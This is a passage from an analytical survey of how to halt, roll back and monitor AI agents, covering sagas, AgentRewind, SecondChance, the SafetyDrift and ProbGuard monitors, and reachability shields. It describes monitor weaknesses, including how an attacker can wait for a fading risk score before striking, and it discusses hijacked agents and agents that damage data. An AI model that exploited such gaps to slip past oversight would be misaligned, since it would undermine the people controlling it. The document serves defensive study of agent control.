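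The filter may have raised scores by blocking changes rather than by searching for ways to undo them. The airline entries contain no exact inverses, so a version of the filter that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-8B, gained 0.087 with this version and 0.080 with the full filter. Weak models probably make many changes they shouldn't, so any rule that blocks most changes will raise their scores. The filter also never carries out the undo sequence it finds, though an overseer can read the sequence and notice a mistake in it, which a bare label doesn't allow.

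### Counting how much of a task can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses similar classes to handle a different problem, a user who changes the request while the agent is working, for instance from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. It calls actions idempotent if they change nothing outside the agent, as reading a file does. All other actions are reversible, compensable or irreversible. When the request changes, the paper's program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and goes back to just before it.

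In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again from scratch. A language model rated the final results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, too close to tell apart. The simulation favoured the method because the researchers had labelled every tool correctly in advance and each change of request conflicted with the first compensable action the agent had taken.

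Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio that an overseer could calculate before a run starts. It is the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has twelve tools and three are compensable or irreversible, the ratio is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a quarter of the agent's actions would be hard or impossible to undo. This assumes that the agent uses all its tools equally often, which agents don't do. Waghmare and Sufi put 21% of their tools in R4, while Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions in its sample appeared irreversible. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that counting tools shows which actions an agent could take but is a poor guide to how often it will take them.

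The classifications also differ on ordinary actions. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as R4. A correction is usually enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time but useless if it leaked a password, even though the agent called the same tool in both cases.

### The same command in different settings

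Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo commands, and whether they worked depended on what else was going on:

- Git, a program that records versions of code, has a command that takes back the latest commit, or saved version. It restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit. After a commit that finished combining two lines of work, it lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress.
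- Deleting a newly created database table restored the earlier state exactly if it was a plain table. A table that numbered its rows automatically left an empty internal table behind. If someone had added a row to a plain table in the meantime, deleting the table still restored the earlier state, but the other person's row was gone.
- Closing a browser tab lost a half-written text in a plain text box in Safari. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab brought the text back. In a box with formatting, none of the three browsers recovered it.

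A registry that lists only "commit", "create table" or "close tab" can't capture these differences. Training an agent to be careful with certain commands has a similar problem. Kovalenko and Redchych found that small models which had learned to ask before destructive actions tied the habit to tool names, and lost much of it with tools they had not seen.

The three requirements for exact restoration help explain why the deletion at PocketOS was hard to classify. A copy of the data existed throughout, so the first requirement was met. Railway could restore the copy but PocketOS could not, so the deletion was R3 for PocketOS and possibly R1 for Railway. Even Railway could not undo the disruption the missing data had already caused at the rental firms.

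Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on both the action and its setting, including the saved state, the authority to restore it and the people who have already seen the result. Waghmare and Sufi's software accounts for part of that setting. A company can lower a private file edit to R1 by promising to save a copy first, but the original class applies unless the software receives confirmation of the copy before each call. The software can't check whether the copy is complete or whether a colleague has since changed the file. Some of these conditions can also change while the agent does nothing, for example when a backup expires, so an overseer who looked up the class when the run began would need to check it again.

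## Half-finished work: rollback, compensation and the harm that stopping can do

In the payments example, stopping a good run caused the same loss at every check, because a run that ended early left nothing half-done. Many other jobs do leave work half-done when they are stopped early. Suppose an agent moves the 1,000 customers of a subscription business from an old database to a new one in five steps. Every midnight, a billing program charges each customer it finds in either database.

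| Last step before the halt | What is left |
|---|---|
| **1. Lock the old database against changes** | All records are in the old database, but customers can't cancel or update a card |
| **2. Copy the records to the new database** | Both databases hold every record, so at midnight all 1,000 customers pay twice |
| **3. Delete the records from the old database** | Customers pay once, but still can't change anything |
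| **4. Open the new database for changes** | Everything works, but customers don't have the new login link |
| **5. Email the link to the customers** | Nothing is unfinished |

A halt partway through a step leaves some records changed and others unchanged. If the agent stops after deleting 400 records from the old database, the other 600 customers are still in both databases and pay twice. The order of the steps matters too, because an agent that deleted the records before writing them to the new database could leave them in neither.

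The evidence an overseer needs before stopping the run therefore depends on the step. Suppose the double charges would cost 20. As before, losing the work of a good run costs 1 and letting a bad run finish costs 50. If nobody can tidy up before midnight, an overseer who has to choose after step 2 between stopping the run and letting it finish should stop it when

20 + (1 − p) < 50p, or p > 21/51

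That is a probability of about 41%, compared with 2% in the payments example. The overseer can avoid this choice by pausing the billing program as well, or by having another program finish the move. Both options require someone to know that the halt is dangerous.

### The takeoff decision speed

Airline pilots prepare for a similar choice before every takeoff. V1 is the highest speed at which they can start to brake and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which they can lose an engine and still take off safely. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) explains that many airlines want crews to stop for any fault below about 80 to 100 knots. From there to V1, only an engine failure or a problem with handling the aircraft justifies stopping. After V1, the crew should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Most modern aircraft also suppress some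 warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet.

Training slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recommend that the "V1" call end just as the aircraft reaches that speed, so that nobody decides to stop once the aircraft has passed it.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, crews of Western-built jets had rejected an estimated 143,000 of 430 million takeoffs by the end of 2003. More than three-quarters of rejections begin at 80 knots or less, and these almost never end in an accident. But 97 rejected takeoffs ended in an accident or serious incident in which the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and more than 400 people were killed. In 55% of these cases, the crew started to stop above V1. One crew did so because the copilot's window came open four knots above V1, and the aircraft hit a fence and caught fire.

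Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft couldn't stop on the runway. This figure overstates the danger because the sample excludes late stops that ended well. Van Es also judged that 44% of the decisions to stop from 1994 onwards were wrong in hindsight, compared with 51% before that. The FAA found virtually no commercial flights in which the crew chose to continue and then couldn't take off. This finding is probably reliable, since a crash after a crew continued despite a warning light would make the news.

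An overseer of the customer transfer could similarly require much stronger evidence to stop it between steps 2 and 3 than at other times. The comparison is limited because pilots know V1 before they set off, and an aircraft that continues can usually land again. An agent following a planted instruction may do more harm with every step, which makes it more like an aircraft that is unsafe to fly.

### Commit points and sagas

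Databases handle work that stops halfway by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. The database first writes the changes to a log, then records there that the transaction is final, which is called the commit point. If the power fails before the commit point, the database discards the changes when it restarts, and if the power fails afterwards, it completes them from the log. If an agent is copying all 1,000 records in one transaction and stops after 400, it therefore leaves no copies behind.

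A transaction can also span two databases. In two-phase commit, a coordinating program tells both databases to prepare, and each confirms that it can either complete or discard its changes. The coordinator then records one decision for both. This would make the copying and the deletion take effect together, so a halt could not cause double charges. But once a database has confirmed, it must wait for the decision, even if the coordinator has crashed. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) also points to the extra coordination that two-phase commit requires. The method doesn't work for email, because a provider can't guarantee that it can unsend a message.

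Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for jobs that take too long for a single transaction. A saga is a series of small transactions, T₁ to T_n, each with a compensating step, C₁ to C_n. If T_j fails, the system runs

C_{j−1}, …, C₂, C₁

The customer transfer could have these compensating steps:

| Step | Compensating step | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Lock the old database** | Unlock it | Cancellations that customers tried to make in the meantime |
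| **2. Copy the records** | Delete the copies from the new database | Customers' money, if midnight has passed, without separate refunds |
| **3. Delete the old records** | Copy them back from the new database | Anything the first copy left out |
| **4. Open the new database** | Close it again | Access for customers until the old database reopens |
| **5. Email the login link** | Email a correction | The customers' ignorance of the first email |

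The reverse order matters because running C₂ before C₃ would delete the only remaining copies. Even in the right order, both databases hold every record again between C₃ and C₂, and a halt there would cause the same double charges as before. An overseer therefore has to be as careful about stopping a recovery as about stopping the original job.

A saga handles the email step worst. If the agent sent each customer somebody else's link, a correction would not undo the disclosure. Such a step is best run last, after everything that might fail.

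### Sagas for agents

SagaLLM applies this method to groups of cooperating agents. It records the data they work on, each action they take, a compensating action for each, and the dependencies between actions. If a flight booking fails, it can use these dependencies to cancel the hotel and the train. Language models work out the compensating actions and can make mistakes.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified saga method alongside their own filter, POLAR, on the same customer-service tasks. The saga method raised the average score in seven of eighteen combinations of model and task type, but lowered it in all six that used the two strongest models. This was not a test of the full SagaLLM. The scores measured how well the agents did their tasks, so they may not reflect damage the method prevented.

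STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, repairs faults in cloud services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system splits a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent lists the actions taken, and a severity score determines whether to keep or reverse them. This approach suits repairs where the aim is to avoid making a broken service worse. But the score has to capture the damage, and a service can look healthy while charging customers twice. A review of the field, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), found that the evidence for such safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from test systems and code repositories, with only one study of agents in production.

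The list of actions to reverse also has to survive the halt. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) tested a system that kept its log in the same process as everything else, and every session that had a fault was lost. Killing all the processes on a machine, as Yue did, could destroy the information needed to clean up.

### AgentRewind: restoring the files and the context

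A rollback that restores only the files can also confuse the agent. The abandoned attempt would still be in its context, the text the model works from, so the agent might assume that the undone changes were still in place. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both the context and the agent's working folder at each decision. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores both the files and the context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

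They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, mostly with GPT-5.4. Each task had several requirements, and after every submission a program reported the first one the agent had failed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| **No rewinding** | 62.2% |
| **Full AgentRewind** | 87.8% |
| **Without restoring the context** | 65.9% |
| **Without the note** | 51.2% |
| **Without restoring the files** | 43.9% |

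Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. When the agent's context was rewound but its files were not, it had to work with changes it no longer remembered making. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full system raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch after each failure lowered it to 70.8%.

In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. Its program had a wrong setting and overwrote them. The version without rewinding tried to recreate the files, but its copies didn't match the originals. The restarting version got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the files were overwritten, kept the repairs and completed the task.

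The choice of checkpoint matters for the same reason. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a second model to look for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. Their method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't reverse a network request or a change in an outside service, so if the two customer databases ran on other machines, it could not undo any of the five steps. The agent could also tell from the feedback after each submission when it was stuck, but a company's agent may have no program that gives such feedback.

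### How often agents repair their own mistakes

If no checkpoint exists, an overseer might stop the run and ask the agent to repair the damage. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how well this works. They collected 129 errors, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other tool-based tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had up to twelve models continue from there.

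| Help given to the agent | Errors corrected, out of 1,437 attempts |
|---|---|
| **None** | 28 |
| **A notice that an earlier action was wrong** | 33 |
| **The location of the wrong action** | 33 |
| **Guidance on how to repair it** | 151 |

An alarm alone gives the agent about as much information as the notice, which made almost no difference, so the overseer also has to supply the repair. Even then, correcting the error was often not enough, because a complete recovery also required the agent to finish the task and, in customer service, to tell the user about the mistake. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and 27% with guidance.

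These rates make the models look worse at recovery than they are, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and Dokme and colleagues didn't know whether another 57 could be fixed. With guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from 54% of the errors that had a known fix in the tasks it attempted. Ten of the other eleven models were open-weight, and stronger models would probably do better. But for any model, success on the original task is a poor sign of recovery. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful attempts left the error in place, and some of those errors were duplicate payments.

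For 30 runs, they also checked whether the error was still fixable after each later step. In nine runs they could identify exactly when correction became impossible, and it was always at the wrong action itself. In another 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. An alarm after the error would have been too late in those nine runs but would have left plenty of time for correction in the 14. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, so in other jobs more errors may become unfixable between the wrong action and the end of the run.

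People also disagree about what a good repair is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans and found that people usually preferred quick, narrow repairs to thorough ones. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

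They used the comparisons to train a small model that picks one of ten plans an agent proposes. They estimated that, across 50 simulated incidents, people would prefer the resulting repairs 67% of the time over those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. In one incident, an agent had posted employees' personal information in a public chat channel. It deleted the message, checked who had access to the file and shared the file in the right channel, which limited the disclosure but didn't reverse it.

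### When recovery does harm

Restoring a saved state can erase other people's work. If an agent makes a mistake at two o'clock and somebody restores the whole database at four to its state before the mistake, they also erase two hours of customers' changes. Reversing only the agent's changes avoids this, unless a customer has since edited the same record, in which case somebody has to decide which version to keep.

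A cleanup can destroy work even if nobody has touched that work recently. In one task from Zhuang and colleagues, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that coworkers lost when someone deleted their branches. That work survives only in old saved versions that no branch includes. If the agent deletes those versions first, the work can't be recovered.

Recovery can also repeat an action outside the restored system. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, fails at a later step, and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. AgentRewind doesn't repeat actions from before the checkpoint, because it restores their results from a log. For actions after the checkpoint, the agent depends on its own note. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a careless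 restoration can also revive a permission that has since expired.

The same confusion can arise without a rollback. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on 36 faults involving changes to outside systems. According to Dokme and colleagues, these include cases where a call changes something but its confirmation is lost. An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether to try again. A common remedy is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the bank ignores a repeat. But the number has to be stored outside the checkpoint, since an agent that has been rolled back might otherwise generate a new one.

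Agents sometimes damage other data during a repair, or undo the repair later. In SecondChance, guided agents corrected 25 errors in the personal-app tasks, but in four cases they changed something they should have left alone. In another set of tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected an error with guidance later reversed the correction.

### Moving the point of no return later

It is often better to design the job so that a halt does less harm. With staging, the agent prepares its changes where they have no effect, and a single later step puts them into force. In the customer transfer, a setting could tell the billing program which database to use. The agent would copy and check the records, then change the setting. Whether a halt comes before or after that change, the billing program uses only one database, so nobody pays twice. However, someone has to adapt the billing program, and customers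 may change their details while the agent is copying the records.

Delayed execution holds an accepted action for a while before carrying it out, as when a mail program waits ten minutes before sending. Cancelling the email in that time prevents the disclosure. The delays add up if each step needs the result of the one before, so an agent that sends ten emails and waits for each reply before sending the next would lose 100 minutes. If the agent carries on without waiting, its later steps may depend on an email that someone then cancels.

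An undo window lets the action take effect but keeps the old state for a fixed time. Railway, for example, keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Other people can see the result and act on it before it is undone, so the window protects the data better than it protects the people who rely on it. The old state also takes up storage, and if it contains personal details, an intruder can still steal them.

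The window can also become less useful well before it closes. Suppose the business keeps the old customer records for 30 days, and each customer has a 2% chance of changing something each day. After ten days, about 180 of the 1,000 old records are out of date, and after thirty days about 450 are. The business can still go back on the last day, but only by losing those changes or copying them to the old database.

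## SafetyDrift: estimating the point of no return from past runs

When a company can't redesign a job to make stopping safer, an overseer can still use past runs to estimate how likely the current one is to end in harm. SafetyDrift, which Dhodapkar and Pishori published in March 2026, does this with a Markov chain much like the one in the three-state customer email example. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, about nine times each, and used 285 of the 357 recorded runs to estimate the chain's probabilities.

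### From tool calls to risk levels

SafetyDrift describes the state of a run by three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials)
- the most powerful tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
- how reversible its latest action is (fully, partially or not at all)

These make 60 combinations, and twelve rules sort them into five risk levels: *safe*, *mild*, *elevated*, *critical* and *violated*. In the run with the customer emails, searching an internal database leaves the level at *safe*. Reading emails that contain personal details raises it to *mild*, and saving them to a file keeps it there. Sending an email then raises the level straight to *violated*, because the agent has seen sensitive data and done something irreversible over the network.

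The training runs contained 2,375 steps from one level to the next, with these frequencies:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mild** | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| **Elevated** | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| **Critical** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| **Violated** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A run at *mild* can reach a violation within two steps by violating at once, by staying at *mild* and then violating, or by rising to *elevated* and then violating:

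0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

For *h* steps, one raises the matrix to the power *h* and reads the entry in the last column. Within five steps, the rounded numbers give about 27% from *safe*, 45% from *mild* and 30% from either *elevated* or *critical*.

*Mild* comes out as more dangerous than *critical* because the matrix mixes different types of task. Many of the steps at *mild* came from communication tasks, where the agent soon sent an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore estimated a separate matrix for each type, and within each type a higher level meant a higher risk.

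| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research and communication** | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| **Data handling** | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| **System administration** | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any level |
| **Code debugging** | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any level |

### The monitor's results

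The monitor looks up the current risk level in the matrix for that type of task and raises an alarm if the probability of a violation is above a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation. They compared it with a filter that flags network tools and certain uses of code, and with Claude Haiku judging each step either on its own or together with the three most recent actions.

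| Monitor | Violations caught (95% interval) | False alarms (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword filter** | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |
| **Claude Haiku, one step** | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
| **Claude Haiku, recent actions** | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |
| **SafetyDrift** | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |

SafetyDrift caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised four false alarms in the 34 other runs. Knowing the type of task would probably have been enough to achieve this apparently large improvement. The test set had roughly the same mix as the full data, so it should have contained about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging all 40 without looking at any actions would also have caught 36 violations and raised four false alarms.

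The monitor still has one advantage over that rule, because it lets the agent work until the risk rises. But every communication run in the test ended in a violation, so the test doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish harmful communication runs from harmless ones. For the same reason, the 85% figure mainly reflects how soon the agent sent its email.

Most test runs probably also repeated tasks from the training set, because Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data by run. This overlap can raise a detector's score a lot. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) cite an earlier detector whose score for separating attacks from normal runs was up to 25.8 points higher with a random split than with one that kept training and test tasks separate.

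### What counts as a violation

The labels come mostly from tool names and file sensitivity, and the classifier never reads what the agent sent. An agent that reads customers' emails and then sends a colleague a properly anonymised summary gets the same label as one that attaches the raw records. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. This labelling also makes the comparison with Claude Haiku less fair, because a judge that correctly approved a harmless email would be scored as missing a violation.

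The rules can flag a leak even when nothing has left the company. For example, an agent might email a colleague a question, read the customer records, then permanently delete a temporary file. The run counts as *violated* because the agent has used the network, seen sensitive data and done something irreversible.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. They get this result because their chain has no state for finishing the job. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar chain to agents' runs but gives it two absorbing states, success and failure. If a run at *critical* also had a 10% chance of finishing at each step, its chance of ever reaching a violation would fall from 100% to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.10), or 41%. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the result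 applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and that the probability over the expected length of a task is more relevant. But the five-step figures also assume that the run lasts another five steps, and the average run had only about eight in total.

SafetyDrift's "point of no return" is also only a forecast. In communication tasks, the alarm typically goes off at *mild*, the level SafetyDrift identifies as nearly a point of no return. The agent has read the data by then but has not sent it, so blocking the email would still prevent the leak. But nobody has tested what happens after an alarm, because the 72 runs were recordings.

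### When harmful runs are rare

In the test, 36 of SafetyDrift's 40 alarms were correct. But more than half of the test runs contained a violation, which would be a disastrous rate for a company's agents. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

With one harmful run in 100, this gives

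0.01 × 0.947 / (0.01 × 0.947 + 0.99 × 0.118) ≈ 7.5%

Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch nine or ten harmful ones and flag about 117 harmless ones. The false alarm rate could be from 5% to 27%, and that uncertainty alone means the share of correct alarms could be from about 16% down to about 3%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the company's good runs resemble those in the test. SafetyDrift's false alarms probably came mostly from data-handling tasks, so a company whose agents mainly handle data could get many more. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect with one of their own detectors. When 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were correct, but that figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless runs looked suspicious. They also reviewed eleven published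 evaluations of detectors for agents, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. None of the evaluations varied that share.

People who watch computer networks for intruders have had this problem for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the basic argument to Axelsson and cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had an ordinary business explanation.

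Harmful runs may be much rarer than one in 100. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months and that about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the most serious kind. These figures exclude any harmful runs the monitor missed. At SafetyDrift's false alarm rate, ten million harmless runs would produce nearly 1.2 million alarms.

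Stopping a run can be justified even when the alarm is usually wrong. In the payments example, the harm cost 50 times as much as stopping a good run, so the overseer should stop at any probability of harm above about 2% if no further check is coming. With the same costs, if one run in 100 were harmful, a SafetyDrift alarm would raise the probability to 7.5%, and the overseer should stop the run. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the alarm would raise it to only 0.8%, and the overseer should let the run continue.

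Another option is to check the alarms before acting on them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were on safe runs. Its method trains a second model to find the likely false alarms, using runs already known to be safe. Many of those runs never set off the monitor, so a carelessly trained second model would learn to copy the monitor, including its mistakes.

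### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), first released as Pro2Guard, also learns a Markov chain from past runs, but an expert chooses what the states describe. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The expert turns this rule into three yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program removes any that make no sense.

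ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved between states. For household tasks, it adds one to the count of every transition that the expert's rules allow, so that an allowed transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose the rules allow four next states from a given state, one of them unsafe, and past runs left that state three times but never for the unsafe one. The estimated probability of moving to the unsafe state is then (0 + 1)/(3 + 4), or about 14%. In rarely visited states, the estimate depends more on this correction than on the data.

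During a run, a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes by either halting the run or adding to the agent's prompt a warning that describes the rule and the current situation. With θ at 0.9, for instance, a probability of 0.86 would trigger an intervention.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The last column below gives the completion rate expected from halting runs at random until the unsafe rate was equally low.

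| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completed with random halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| **Halt, θ = 0.3** | 29.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
| **Halt, θ = 0.5** | 21.4% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
| **Halt, θ = 0.7** | 5.2% | 20.3% | 7.6% |
| **Halt, θ = 0.9** | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| **Warn, θ = 0.9** | 14.1% | 47.7% | 20.6% |

Halting on the predictions always beat halting at random, so the predictions clearly contain some information. But the strictest setting had a low unsafe rate mostly because it stopped nearly everything. Warning the agent preserved far more work, although about one run in seven was still unsafe.

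In a driving simulator whose software contains no language model, ProbGuard gave some warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That longest warning came at θ = 0.7, a setting that also flagged every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard flagged 75% of the safe scenarios. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the average warning ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01 seconds. ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate a probability, so the shortest warnings would be too short to use.

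The estimates rest on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. The researchers calculate that the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the probabilities are within ten percentage points of the truth. The driving models would need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker guarantee. Even with that many runs, the guarantee assumes that the expert asked the right questions. It also covers the error in the probabilities rather than the false alarm rate, which E-valuator is designed to limit.

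*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates the evidence for ProbGuard as very low because the tests covered only two domains. It suggests using probabilities for early warnings and reserving hard blocks for the most certain and severe violations. That seems sensible, because a probability learned from past runs may be wrong for a new model or a hijacked agent, while some hard blocks rest on bounds that hold for any agent.

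### Carrying risk from one run to the next

SafetyDrift keeps track of the most sensitive data an agent has seen, but only until the run ends. Many agents now work in a loop. A support agent, for example, may handle one ticket after another, each as a new run. If it copies customer records into its permanent notes during one ticket and emails them out during the next, a monitor that resets after each run may never link the two actions.

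Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, keep a risk score that survives from one run to the next. After run *i*, the score is

Ξ_i = max(r_i, γ × Ξ_{i−1})

where r_i is the strongest evidence of an attack in that run and γ is 0.7. The score therefore fades if nothing else happens, which gives a patient attacker an opening. Suppose a run produces evidence of 0.8, and the system blocks risky work while the score is at least 0.5. After one quiet run, the score is 0.56 and the block holds. After two, it is 0.392 and the attacker can go ahead.

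To prevent this, Wu and colleagues set γ to 1 for good once the agent or an outsider breaks a rule that a program can check, such as by resubmitting rejected work or tampering with the agent's memory. A language model's suspicion alone doesn't trigger this latch, and neither does a legitimate action with a large impact. They tested three versions with 200 attacks at each waiting time:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded after 1 quiet run | After 2 | After 4 |
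|---|---|---|---|
| **Score resets after every run** | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| **Score fades** | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| **Score latches** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the researchers designed the attacks to wait for the score to fade. Taking the maximum also means that small pieces of evidence never add up, so ten runs that each score 0.3 give a combined score of only 0.3. The full system tries to address this with separate checks for harmful work that an attacker has split across several runs.

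A latch also makes a false alarm much more harmful, because it restricts every later run. In the test, the system completed all the work in normal use, but it did not finish all the work in any episode where an attacker's only aim was to trigger the latch. The tested version had no way to release the latch, and Wu and colleagues recommend adding one that requires proof of who is releasing it and for which work.

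## A shield for a file-system agent: reachability against the worst case

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard estimate their probabilities from one agent's behavior, so the estimates may not hold for a new model or a hijacked one. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, avoids this problem by assuming the worst case for whatever the designer can't control.

### Working backwards from the harm

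For the car that can slow down by 8 m/s every second, the state is its speed and its distance from the wall, and the unsafe set contains the states in which it has hit the wall. The car needs about 6 m to stop from 10 m/s, 25 m from 20 m/s and 56 m from 30 m/s. If it has less room than that, it will crash however hard the driver brakes. All such states, together with the unsafe set, form the backward reachable tube. A backward reachable set contains only the states that lead to harm at exactly the end of a chosen period. The tube is usually more useful for safety because, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes, one violation at any moment makes a run unsafe.

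To find the tube, an engineer starts with the unsafe set, adds every state from which the system will be inside it a moment later whatever the controller does, and then repeats this with the larger set. Often something besides the controller also affects the system. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that have to stay five miles apart. The calculation treats one pilot as the controller and the other as an opponent who tries to bring the aircraft together. A state is safe only if the first pilot can keep the distance whatever the opponent does.

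For systems that change continuously, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation describes this game:

∂G/∂t + max_a min_b [∇G · f(x, a, b)] = 0, with G(0, x) = g(x)

Here *x* is the state, *a* is the controller's choice, *b* is the opponent's, and *f* gives the resulting change in the state. The function *g* measures the distance from the unsafe set and is zero or negative inside it. Time runs from a negative *t* up to 0, and G(t, x) is the final distance if both sides play as well as they can. The backward reachable set contains the states where G is zero or less. A similar equation gives the backward reachable tube.

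Engineers usually solve the equation on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 points for each variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 grid points, and six variables require a trillion. An agent's transcript has no such equation, so the method needs a short list of states instead.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used a list like this to build a shield, a filter between an agent and its environment that blocks actions not permitted in the current state. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct an unsafe choice after the agent makes it, and otherwise it should not interfere. For example, if a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow it down long before anything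 abnormal happens.

### A shield for tool calls

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a shield for language-model agents. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has made an irreversible call. Each combination of answers is a state. The shield lists the tool calls the agent may make in each state, and the list always includes HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person.

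Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe. Under this assumption, somebody can still prevent the harm from every state in which it hasn't happened yet, so the tube for a perfect controller contains only the unsafe set. The danger is that the agent won't halt. The shield's designer therefore treats the agent as the opponent and calculates the probability of harm if it always makes the worst permitted call:

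V_k(s) = max over permitted *a* of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′)

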